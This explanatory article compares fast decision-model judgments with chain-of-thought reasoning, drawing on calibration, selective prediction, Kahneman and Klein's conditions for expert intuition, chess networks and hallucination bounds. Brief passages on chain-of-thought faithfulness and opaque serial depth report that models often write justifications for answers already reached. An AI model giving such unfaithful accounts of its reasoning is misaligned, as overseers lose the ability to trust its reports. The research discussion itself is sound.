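# When to trust a model's fast, unexplained judgment over step-by-step reasoning

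## What is the difference between a fast judgment and step-by-step reasoning?

In a fast judgment, or direct answer, an AI language model answers without first writing any intermediate steps. A model using step-by-step reasoning writes those steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Fast judgments take less time and money, which suits them to small decisions inside software, such as routing a request or flagging a harmful message, but they come without reasons. Human experts also make judgments they can't explain, and psychologists say that trust in these should depend on whether the environment is regular and whether the expert has practiced with clear feedback.

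Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer page, records how two models handled one support ticket. The customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced, two contractors need their pay by Friday, and the company's status page shows nothing wrong. One question for the models was whether the customer was asking for a refund. Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that produces no text, returned a probability of 0.07 for yes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got the question in an ordinary text prompt, wrote "No". Each model answered three other questions about the ticket in the same request, which took Jev 0.45 seconds and Gemini 1.38.

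Neither model gave a reason on the refund question. A model that wrote its steps first might produce something like this (the wording is invented): "The customer reports failed payouts. A payout is money that the company sends out, whereas a refund returns money that the customer paid in. The message asks for an explanation and mentions no purchase, so this is not a refund request." This is the same answer the two models gave, but it follows more computation and gives readers written steps to help them decide whether to believe it.

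### Tokens, forward passes and written steps

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recombines the numbers from the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. It produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the model then adds the new token to the sequence and runs again with the full sequence as input.

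This arrangement makes reading much faster than writing. The whole ticket exists before the model starts, so each layer can process all its tokens in parallel. Hume (2026) stresses in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* that the layers still run one after another, but that the long wait in ordinary use comes from writing, because the model must choose each token before it can start on the next. A long ticket with a one-token answer therefore needs roughly one pass, while a 200-token answer needs 200.

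A chain of thought uses that loop. What the model works out and writes down in one pass is available at the bottom of the stack in the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones. A token can depend only on the tokens before it, so reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have helped to produce that answer, however sensible they look. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an early paper on the technique, put the steps after the answer as a control to test whether the model depended on them.

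Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training rewards chains that help solve hard problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this incentive differs from imitating human text, and that scaling it up far enough would weaken the incentive to keep the chain readable. Many reasoning models also have a setting that turns the thinking off, in which case the same network gives a fast judgment.

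### How scores become a probability

The model does not have to write a word to express a judgment. Suppose it must send a ticket to billing, technical support or the accounts team, and a single forward pass yields a score for each, a *logit* in the jargon. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard form, in which $z_k$ is the score of option $k$ and $K$ is the number of options:

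$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 3 for billing, 1 for technical support and 0 for accounts, their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by that total gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. Only the gaps between scores affect the result, so scores of 13, 11 and 10 would give the same values. With two options, the ticket's 0.07 for "yes" would require the score for "no" to be about 2.6 higher than the score for "yes".

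A model can produce these scores in more than one way. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off in two ordinary language models and gave each option a single-token code, such as A or B. They ran one forward pass, kept only the probabilities of the valid codes and rescaled these to sum to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the median share of probability already on valid codes was 0.997 for one model and 1.000 for the other. The drawback is that the model scores a letter, so any bias toward particular letters can affect the scores. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, object that such probabilities depend partly on an option's position and the words that label it. Their model adds a small trained component that scores each option from its full name and description, then applies the softmax to those scores.

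Some systems also return a number called "confidence", which is easy to misread. Jev's documentation defines it for a choice among $K$ options as $(K p_{\max} - 1)/(K - 1)$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Billing's probability of 0.84 becomes a confidence of 0.77, although the model's estimate of its chance of being right is still 0.84. The full distribution can matter more than either number. When Jevals tested Jev on whether a coding agent should run a risky command, ask first or be blocked, Jev gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49, a near tie that the answer "ask" alone would have hidden.

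None of this applies to a percentage that a language model writes in its answer. The model generates "90% confident" as text, and Hume notes that its probability of producing those words does not establish a 90% chance that the answer is right. A softmax output can also be wrong, but it is calculated from the scores that determined the choice.

### Decision models

A decision model is built to return only such probabilities. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, launched Jev in September 2026 as the first "System One model", named after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's label for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision model", the term used here. A request contains a *state*, meaning the text or data to judge, and one or more typed questions. A Choice question picks from up to 255 options, a Score question places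 the state on a described scale of 2 to 10 levels, and a Noul question (short for Bernoulli, after the yes/no probability distribution) returns the probability that a statement is true. The model answers all questions in parallel, and no answer affects another. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* advises developers to ask "gut-check" questions that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and to split up anything that needs extended reasoning. Almeida also says that Jev cannot hallucinate, which is true in the narrow sense that it cannot return an option outside the list, but it can still pick the wrong one. TypeSafe AI has not published the architecture, but Hume inferred from 10,000 test calls that Jev is probably a standard language-model network that stops after reading the input and passes its internal state to a readout. Other makers have since released models of the same type,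 some of which accept images (*OmniDecisionBench*, 2026).

### Fast and unexplained are separate properties

Jev's 0.07 is both fast and unexplained, two properties that people tend to confuse. Here, an answer is fast if producing it required few computing steps in sequence, and unexplained if it comes with no reasons.

A computation with few sequential steps can still be enormous. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but enough people working in parallel can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a neural network's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each has to wait for the one before and none passes through an interpretable step, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662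 operations at the maximum input length. A forward pass uses roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the model performs more than fifty billion operations per token, even though the longest chain is at most 11,662. Doubling the input length adds only 20 operations to that bound. For a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235. These figures are upper limits on what a network could do in sequence, and they don't show how much of that capacity it uses for anything like reasoning.

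Writing out steps raises the limit on how much sequential work a model can do before answering, because each pass can build on the tokens from earlier passes. A model that writes 300 tokens before its answer can do up to 300 passes' worth of sequential work, with a readable token between one pass and the next.

A model can also reason through many steps without showing them. In *latent reasoning*, the network feeds its internal numbers back in as input where an ordinary model would feed in a token. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the computation then doesn't have to take the form of coherent language, and the model can carry several lines of reasoning at once. The answer looks like a fast judgment because nothing is written before it, but it may have taken many steps. A company can also run a reasoning model and hide the chain from the user. Models also commonly answer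 at once and then give reasons on request. Such an answer is fast and explained, but the explanation played no part in producing it.

For most current models, a missing chain of thought probably means few serial steps. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth in open models mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They expect that latent-reasoning designs could greatly increase depth, so a developer could change this by using a different architecture.

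### Calibration and coverage

A probability is useful only if it means something, and the usual test is calibration. Guo and colleagues put it this way: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

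If a calibrated model gives many tickets a probability of 0.07 for "refund", about 7 in 100 of them will be refund requests. A single ticket isn't enough to tell whether 0.07 was right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the match into a single figure. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ cases:

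$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model routes ten tickets. On four it has a confidence of 0.95 and gets all four right, a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. On the other six it has a confidence of 0.70 and gets three right, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that without the weights, a bin with a handful of cases would count as much as a full one. The textbook also suggests looking at the largest gap, here 0.20, where a big error would be harmful. Ten tickets are far too few for a reliable estimate.

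A model can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If the same model had attached 0.70 to all ten tickets and got seven right, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its output which three to check. Calibration also varies between neural networks. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the day were overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families were both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration therefore has to be measured for each model, on the kind of case at hand.

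In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high. It escalates the remaining cases, which means passing them to slower reasoning, a stronger model or a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to release the prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. In the ten-ticket example, answering everything gives 70% accuracy, while a confidence threshold of 0.90 gives 100% accuracy at 40% coverage. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy but reduces coverage, and a risk-coverage curve plots the error rate at each level of coverage. Selective prediction works only if the model's errors are concentrated among its less confident answers. A model can meet this condition and still be poorly calibrated, because calibration depends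 on whether confidence matches actual accuracy, not on how it ranks the answers. A well-calibrated model can likewise rank its answers badly.

### The answer, the confidence and the account

Trusting a model's output can mean trusting its answer, its stated confidence, or its account of how it reached the answer, if it gave one. Suppose a model classifies a support ticket as not a refund request, with a confidence of 0.93. A support manager who wants to close the ticket needs the answer to be right. A manager setting a threshold for automatic replies can accept individual mistakes, but needs the confidence to be reliable over thousands of tickets. An auditor who asks whether customers' names influenced the routing needs a truthful account of how the model decided, which a correct answer doesn't provide.

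An answer can be checked by comparing it with what the customer turned out to want, and the model's confidence can be checked by making many such comparisons. The model's account of its reasoning is harder to check. The *faithfulness* of a chain of thought is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the answer, and a chain written before the answer isn't necessarily faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this by cutting a chain off after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If the answer stops changing before the chain ends, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the chain with an ellipsis, or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and reports that models often justify an answer they have already reached on its tasks.

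A decision model doesn't explain its judgments. Willison finds that uncomfortable and asks how anyone would learn which signals led Jev to mark a message as spam, though he grants that a language model's own justification may be neither useful nor accurate. People can still test a decision model by varying its inputs. When Willison had Jev judge whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", wealthy Cupertino came out top and East Palo Alto bottom, a pattern that no single score would have revealed. A company worried about its refund tickets could run a similar test by changing one detail of a message at a time and checking whether the 0.07 score changes.

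## When can a human expert's intuition be trusted?

Human experts sometimes make very good judgments that they can't explain. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't describe how. Clinical psychologists also relied on intuition to predict how patients would fare, but in early comparisons simple formulas nearly always predicted better. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to reconcile these findings. They argued that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular and the expert has practiced in it with clear feedback. They also concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right.

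### Two research traditions

Gary Klein works in naturalistic decision making, a field that studies experienced people at work. The field grew out of research on chess masters, who find strong moves quickly without calculating every possibility. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes one of their tests, in which masters who saw a board briefly recalled it better than weaker players if the position came from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. The masters did better because they knew chess positions, rather than because they had better memories.

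In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire and have no time to list their options. The commanders usually came up with only one course of action, where the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would imagine carrying it out in that building and, if it seemed to work, give the order. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to fix it, and moved to the next most plausible option only if the fix was hard. Klein's team named this *recognition-primed decision*, and researchers later found the same pattern in military command and on offshore oil installations.

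This method includes a deliberate check, so the commanders' record isn't evidence for acting on first impressions alone. In a joint interview with Kahneman in McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people should never act on a gut feeling without worry, and that the feeling is important data that still needs evaluation. Kahneman allowed that people may have to follow their intuition under time pressure.

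The researchers who studied the nurses also identified the cues the nurses relied on. They asked the nurses about specific incidents and drew up a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training program.

Daniel Kahneman's research tradition, called heuristics and biases, began with failures of expert judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violent behavior. The models used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman read Meehl's book while assessing candidates for officer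 training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew how each candidate would turn out, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The feeling persisted even after he saw the figures, and he called it the *illusion of validity*.

The clinicians erred partly because they were inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula for each clinician that copied how that person weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, even though they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people judge similar cases differently from one occasion to the next, while a formula applies the same weights every time.

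The two traditions also judge expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by their reputation among peers and their history of good outcomes, and compare other practitioners with them. Kahneman's colleagues prefer to compare experts' judgments with the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can therefore outperform every novice and still be less accurate than a formula that uses the same information.

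### Recognition and what it requires

Both men accept Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who recognizes a dog, and neither needs to be able to name the cues.

If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognize. Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. There are probably early signs that a burning building will collapse, but probably no public signs of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on them.

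The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn the cues, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. Chase and Simon estimated that chess masters need 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters in 3,000, and a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Daniel Kahneman* (2018), Kahneman later listed quick feedback as a separate third condition, meaning that people must learn almost immediately whether they were right.

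A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable, and a skilled player gets better at spotting favorable bets while still losing many hands. Such a player should be judged by long-run results. Larrick and Feiler report that when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, and that experienced bridge players are almost as well calibrated. In many other kinds of judgment, people who are 90% confident are right only about 70% of the time.

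### Wicked environments

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted the disease, and was always right. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. He had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but the feedback confirmed his false belief that he could detect typhoid early. Robin Hogarth used the case in 2001 to introduce the term *wicked environment*.

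*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more exact by separating the setting where a person learns from the setting where they apply the lesson. An environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. The paper uses the example of a manager who hires people by test score.

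| Learning setting and target setting | What happens to the manager | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random noise | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Learning covers only part of the target | The manager never sees how rejected low scorers would have done | Wicked |
| The target is only part of what was learned | Strong candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
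| They overlap in part | New hires get excellent mentors, which inflates their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which don't affect performance | Wicked |

Prediction can be harder in a kind but very noisy environment than in a mildly wicked one. A larger sample helps against noise, but it may not help in a wicked environment. For example, a manager who sees only the people he hired may learn nothing more about the people he rejected from another thousand hires.

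Hogarth and Soyer also tested the remedy that the theory implies, which is to engineer better feedback. They gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes of the random process one after another. The participants' judgments were then quite accurate. This is good evidence that feedback matters, although a simulated random process is far simpler than a hospital ward.

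### Skill in one task and not the next

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop expertise. The successes included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. The failures included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful fields differed in having predictable outcomes and good feedback, among other features. Shanteau also found that experts did better when judging things that don't change much, such as soil and grain.

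Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some tasks in a job but not others *fractionated expertise*, and they think it is the rule. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but poor at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Skill can differ even between questions that sound alike. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can value a company's stock quite well, because a simple rule based on earnings captures most of its value, but can't reliably predict how the price will change. So "Is this person an expert?" is too broad a question unless it specifies a particular task.

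Experts often can't tell when their own intuition is reliable, because an intuition that comes from long practice feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective schools, although checking the answer takes seconds. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, not on its quality, so several weak reports that repeat each other can make a person very sure.

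The weather forecasters and bridge players are an exception, since their stated confidence was accurate, but they work with stable cues and constant feedback. This suggests that confidence becomes informative under the same conditions that make intuition accurate. If so, an outsider has to check for those conditions before giving an expert's confidence any weight.

### When formulas do better

Meehl's result has held up, in a milder form. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein count 63 of these studies in which formulas did better, 65 with no difference and 8 in which clinicians did better. These counts are near the favorable end for formulas. Grove and colleagues found that formulas were substantially more accurate in 33%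 to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. The pattern was the same however experienced the clinicians were, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found a modest advantage for statistical methods.

Kahneman and Klein think that formulas outperform people in two quite different situations, and they don't take this as proof that people are inept. In the first, validity is low. The cues are weak, people have trouble detecting them, and a formula gains by using them the same way every time. Their example is loan approval, where few borrowers default and the signs are faint. In the second, validity is so high that people would rarely err except through inattention, as with the automatic trains in airports. Human intuition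 has its best chance between these extremes.

Building a formula also requires the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, conditions that won't soon change, and a benefit that justifies the cost. A fire commander facing an unusual building has few of these. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any formula in use, though they admit that supervisors become less vigilant once a process is automated.

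### Is the standard circular?

If the only sign of a valid environment is that experts succeed in it, then "trust experts in valid environments" means little more than "trust experts who succeed".

The definition avoids the problem because whether stable relationships between cues and events exist doesn't depend on who is judging. These relationships can also be measured. Larrick and Feiler describe a method in which researchers build one model of the judge and a separate model of the task. The task model yields $R_e$, the predictability of the outcome from all the available cues, which sets a ceiling on how well anyone can do over time. No cue predicts the toss of a fair coin, for example, so a run of correct guesses is luck.

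Experts can fail even when valid cues are available, as baseball scouts did. They had watched players for years, and the sport keeps detailed records, yet they gave too much weight to speed and appearance and too little to patience at the plate until statistical analysts corrected them. This case is awkward for Kahneman and Klein's more optimistic claim that valid cues and good feedback will eventually produce skill in talented people. But it also shows that their standard of validity isn't circular, because an environment can meet it whether or not its experts succeed.

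Measuring the task separately also has a weakness, because the model can include only the cues researchers thought of. A model of infant infection built from the medical literature would have left out some of the nurses' best signs and made the task look less predictable than it was. Low measured predictability means only that nobody has demonstrated a regularity yet, not that none exists.

Kahneman and Klein reason in a circle at one point. Philip Tetlock had spent years collecting forecasts from political experts, who did no better than well-read amateurs. Kahneman and Klein inferred from this consistent failure that the environment was at fault, and that long-term political forecasting is impossible. But the political scientist Daniel Treisman has argued that expertise helps most in a middle zone, between events too irregular for anyone to predict and events so regular that amateurs can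 predict them too. Experts could tie with amateurs at either extreme, so a tie alone doesn't show that forecasting is impossible.

### What forecasting tournaments changed

Tetlock reads his 2005 results less bleakly than Kahneman and Klein do. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader, but they did better than chance. The main questions covered only one to five years, so they provided no direct evidence about longer periods.

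Later tournaments made it hard to defend the claim that near-term forecasting has zero validity. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest in which Tetlock's team won the first two years by more than chance could explain. The win was so clear that the agency canceled the rest of the contest, as Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* recounts. The tournament research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others still found that specialists had a hard time beating well-informed generalists, so credentials were a poor guide to forecasting skill. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner attribute the best forecasters' success to methods that others can learn, so the skill wasn't pure intuition either.

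A two-year contest can't show how well people forecast 25 years ahead, so Tetlock and colleagues returned to forecasts they had collected in 1988 and 1997 and could score only in 2022. Forecasters had estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers, or would see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the team scored how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

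On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75, so specialists had no advantage, just as in the earlier research. Yet both groups scored well above chance on borders, which is a problem for the argument from expert failure. The environment contained usable regularities, but specialist training didn't help people find them.

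Restricting the claim of near-zero validity to longer-range forecasts is therefore not enough. Some political questions are predictable 25 years ahead and others much less so, and the topic can matter more than the time horizon. Treisman's explanation is that building a bomb has a fairly well-defined set of necessary conditions, while borders change for many reasons specific to each case.

The samples behind this result were tiny, with four nuclear specialists among 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. A decision-maker who acted whenever specialists gave at least a 30% chance of a change would have caught 82% of the changes within five years, with 4% false alarms. But Pakistan's tests in 1998 were the only change within five years, so the 82% appears to reflect nine of 11 specialists being right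 about one country. Tetlock and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of a fluke. The questions were also about slow-moving matters, chosen to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

If the nuclear result is real, it also complicates the requirement for rapid feedback, because none of the forecasters could have practiced on 25-year forecasts and learned the results. They had instructions to give "rapid-fire" guesses, and most finished about 63 nuclear estimates in around an hour. Larrick and Feiler say a possible explanation is that people don't have to learn every regularity from their own mistakes. Medical students learn what thousands of earlier studies have found before they practice on patients. Specialists in nuclear weapons may likewise have learned from other people's work which countries had the means and the motive.

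Few experiments test this directly. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt point out in *When should I trust my gut?* that little research compares intuition with analysis under different circumstances. Their two experiments, on basketball and on spotting fake designer handbags, compared people with more and less expertise, so they tell us something about practice but not about how regular the environment is. A study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe comes closer to showing what practice does. Trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately if they read a list of the visible signs before looking at the photograph. Experienced doctors did worse with the list, apparently because they already had a good routine for picking out the signs that mattered.

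Tetlock and colleagues have proposed testing whether borrowed knowledge can replace personal feedback. In a new tournament running to 2049, researchers would give novices a checklist of the known steps to a nuclear weapon and see whether it turns them into "instant experts". Tetlock and colleagues expect a similar checklist to help much less with questions about borders.

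## Which tasks are regular enough for a model to judge without reasoning?

Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trusting intuition is a valid environment. For a model, this can be checked by measuring how well its input predicts the answer. Evaluating chess positions is about as regular as a task can be, guessing strangers' birthdays offers no pattern to learn, and forecasting world events falls somewhere between. A model can also learn cues that are reliable in training but fail later, so regularity has to be tested on the kind of case the model will handle.

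### The lens model equation

Suppose a support manager estimates how many hours each ticket will take. The manager can't see the answer, but can see cues such as the length of the message, the product and the number of earlier complaints. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared such cues to a lens through which people see the world. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain how researchers turned his idea into the separate models of task and judge that Larrick and Feiler describe. One linear formula predicts the true hours from the cues, and another predicts the manager's estimates from the same cues. The manager's accuracy then splits into parts:

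$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the first formula's predictions.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the second formula's predictions.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues as the world does.
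- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the judge has picked up something real that both formulas miss, such as an unlisted cue.

For a skilled judge with $G$ = 0.95, $R_s$ = 0.9 and $C$ = 0, achievement is 0.95 × 0.9 × $R_e$. That is about 0.77 when $R_e$ is 0.9, but only about 0.26 when $R_e$ is 0.3. Even a flawless judge, with $G$ and $R_s$ both at 1, would reach only 0.9 and 0.3 on these tasks. More training or a longer chain of thought might improve the judge, but neither can raise the limit set by the environment.

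A positive $C$ can push achievement above the measured $R_e$. When this happens, the researchers' formula has left out some of the regularity, so the true ceiling is higher than they measured.

Karelaia and Hogarth averaged these figures over 259 task environments with human judges. Mean achievement was 0.55, with $G$ at 0.81, $R_s$ at 0.80 and $R_e$ at 0.79. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* covers 43 tasks and gives a lower mean achievement of 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in some other professions. In the larger collection, people matched the environment about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. Achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) than with predictability (0.40), so a low score alone doesn't show that a task is hard.

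The equation also works for a model, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still have an $R_s$ below 1, because a network can combine cues in ways that no linear formula reproduces.

### Chess without search

In chess, every piece is visible and the rules fix what can follow, so the cues are stable and dense. Strong programs traditionally searched through millions of continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading search program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, the network scored each legal move and chose the best, without examining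 the replies.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the term "master" because nobody has tested these networks in the slow games needed to settle a grandmaster claim.

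*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved on the 2024 network's rating of 2299, reaching 2374 on the same scale with a single forward pass per move and 2466 by scoring every legal move. Written reasoning had done less for chess. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

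Search still adds a great deal to a chess network's first choice. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move. Low validity can't explain that gap, because the board and the rules completely determine a position's value. The network's first choice leaves out useful calculation. Long multiplication also needs steps, even though it is perfectly regular.

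A task can be fully regular and still be unpredictable from the inputs a model receives. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the 2024 network received only the current board, so it could not detect repetitions. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for them.

### Facts with no pattern

A person's name does not determine their birthday, so a model must guess the date unless it was in the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that a model trained only on true statements will still invent facts of this kind, and that one can estimate roughly how often from the training data.

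1. Training text is a sample of the facts that people write down, and it misses some. The chance that the next fact someone writes is one that the sample missed is the *missing mass*.
2. The share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the missing mass. If 20 of 100 statements give a fact found nowhere else in the sample, about 20% of new statements will give facts that the sample missed.
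3. Early training pushes a model to match the probabilities of the text it learned from. A model that is calibrated in this sense must devote about 20% of its statements to facts it has never seen.
4. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen facts from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
5. Almost all of that 20% will therefore be false.

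Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For random facts of this kind, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears once, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s$ = 0.20, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%.

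The simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) fit the prediction. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% as the share of facts seen once in training increased. Repeating about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements, which is the trade-off the formula implies.

The result depends on the unseen facts being arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, or facts that appear many times in its training data. Kalai and colleagues add that errors on arbitrary facts are inevitable only in base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise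 declines to answer would never invent a birthday.

A decision model can also use probabilities to show that it lacks the information to answer. If it must choose a stranger's birth month from a list, it can correctly give each month a probability of about one in twelve. Written reasoning wouldn't help here, because there is nothing to reason from, but looking up the date would.
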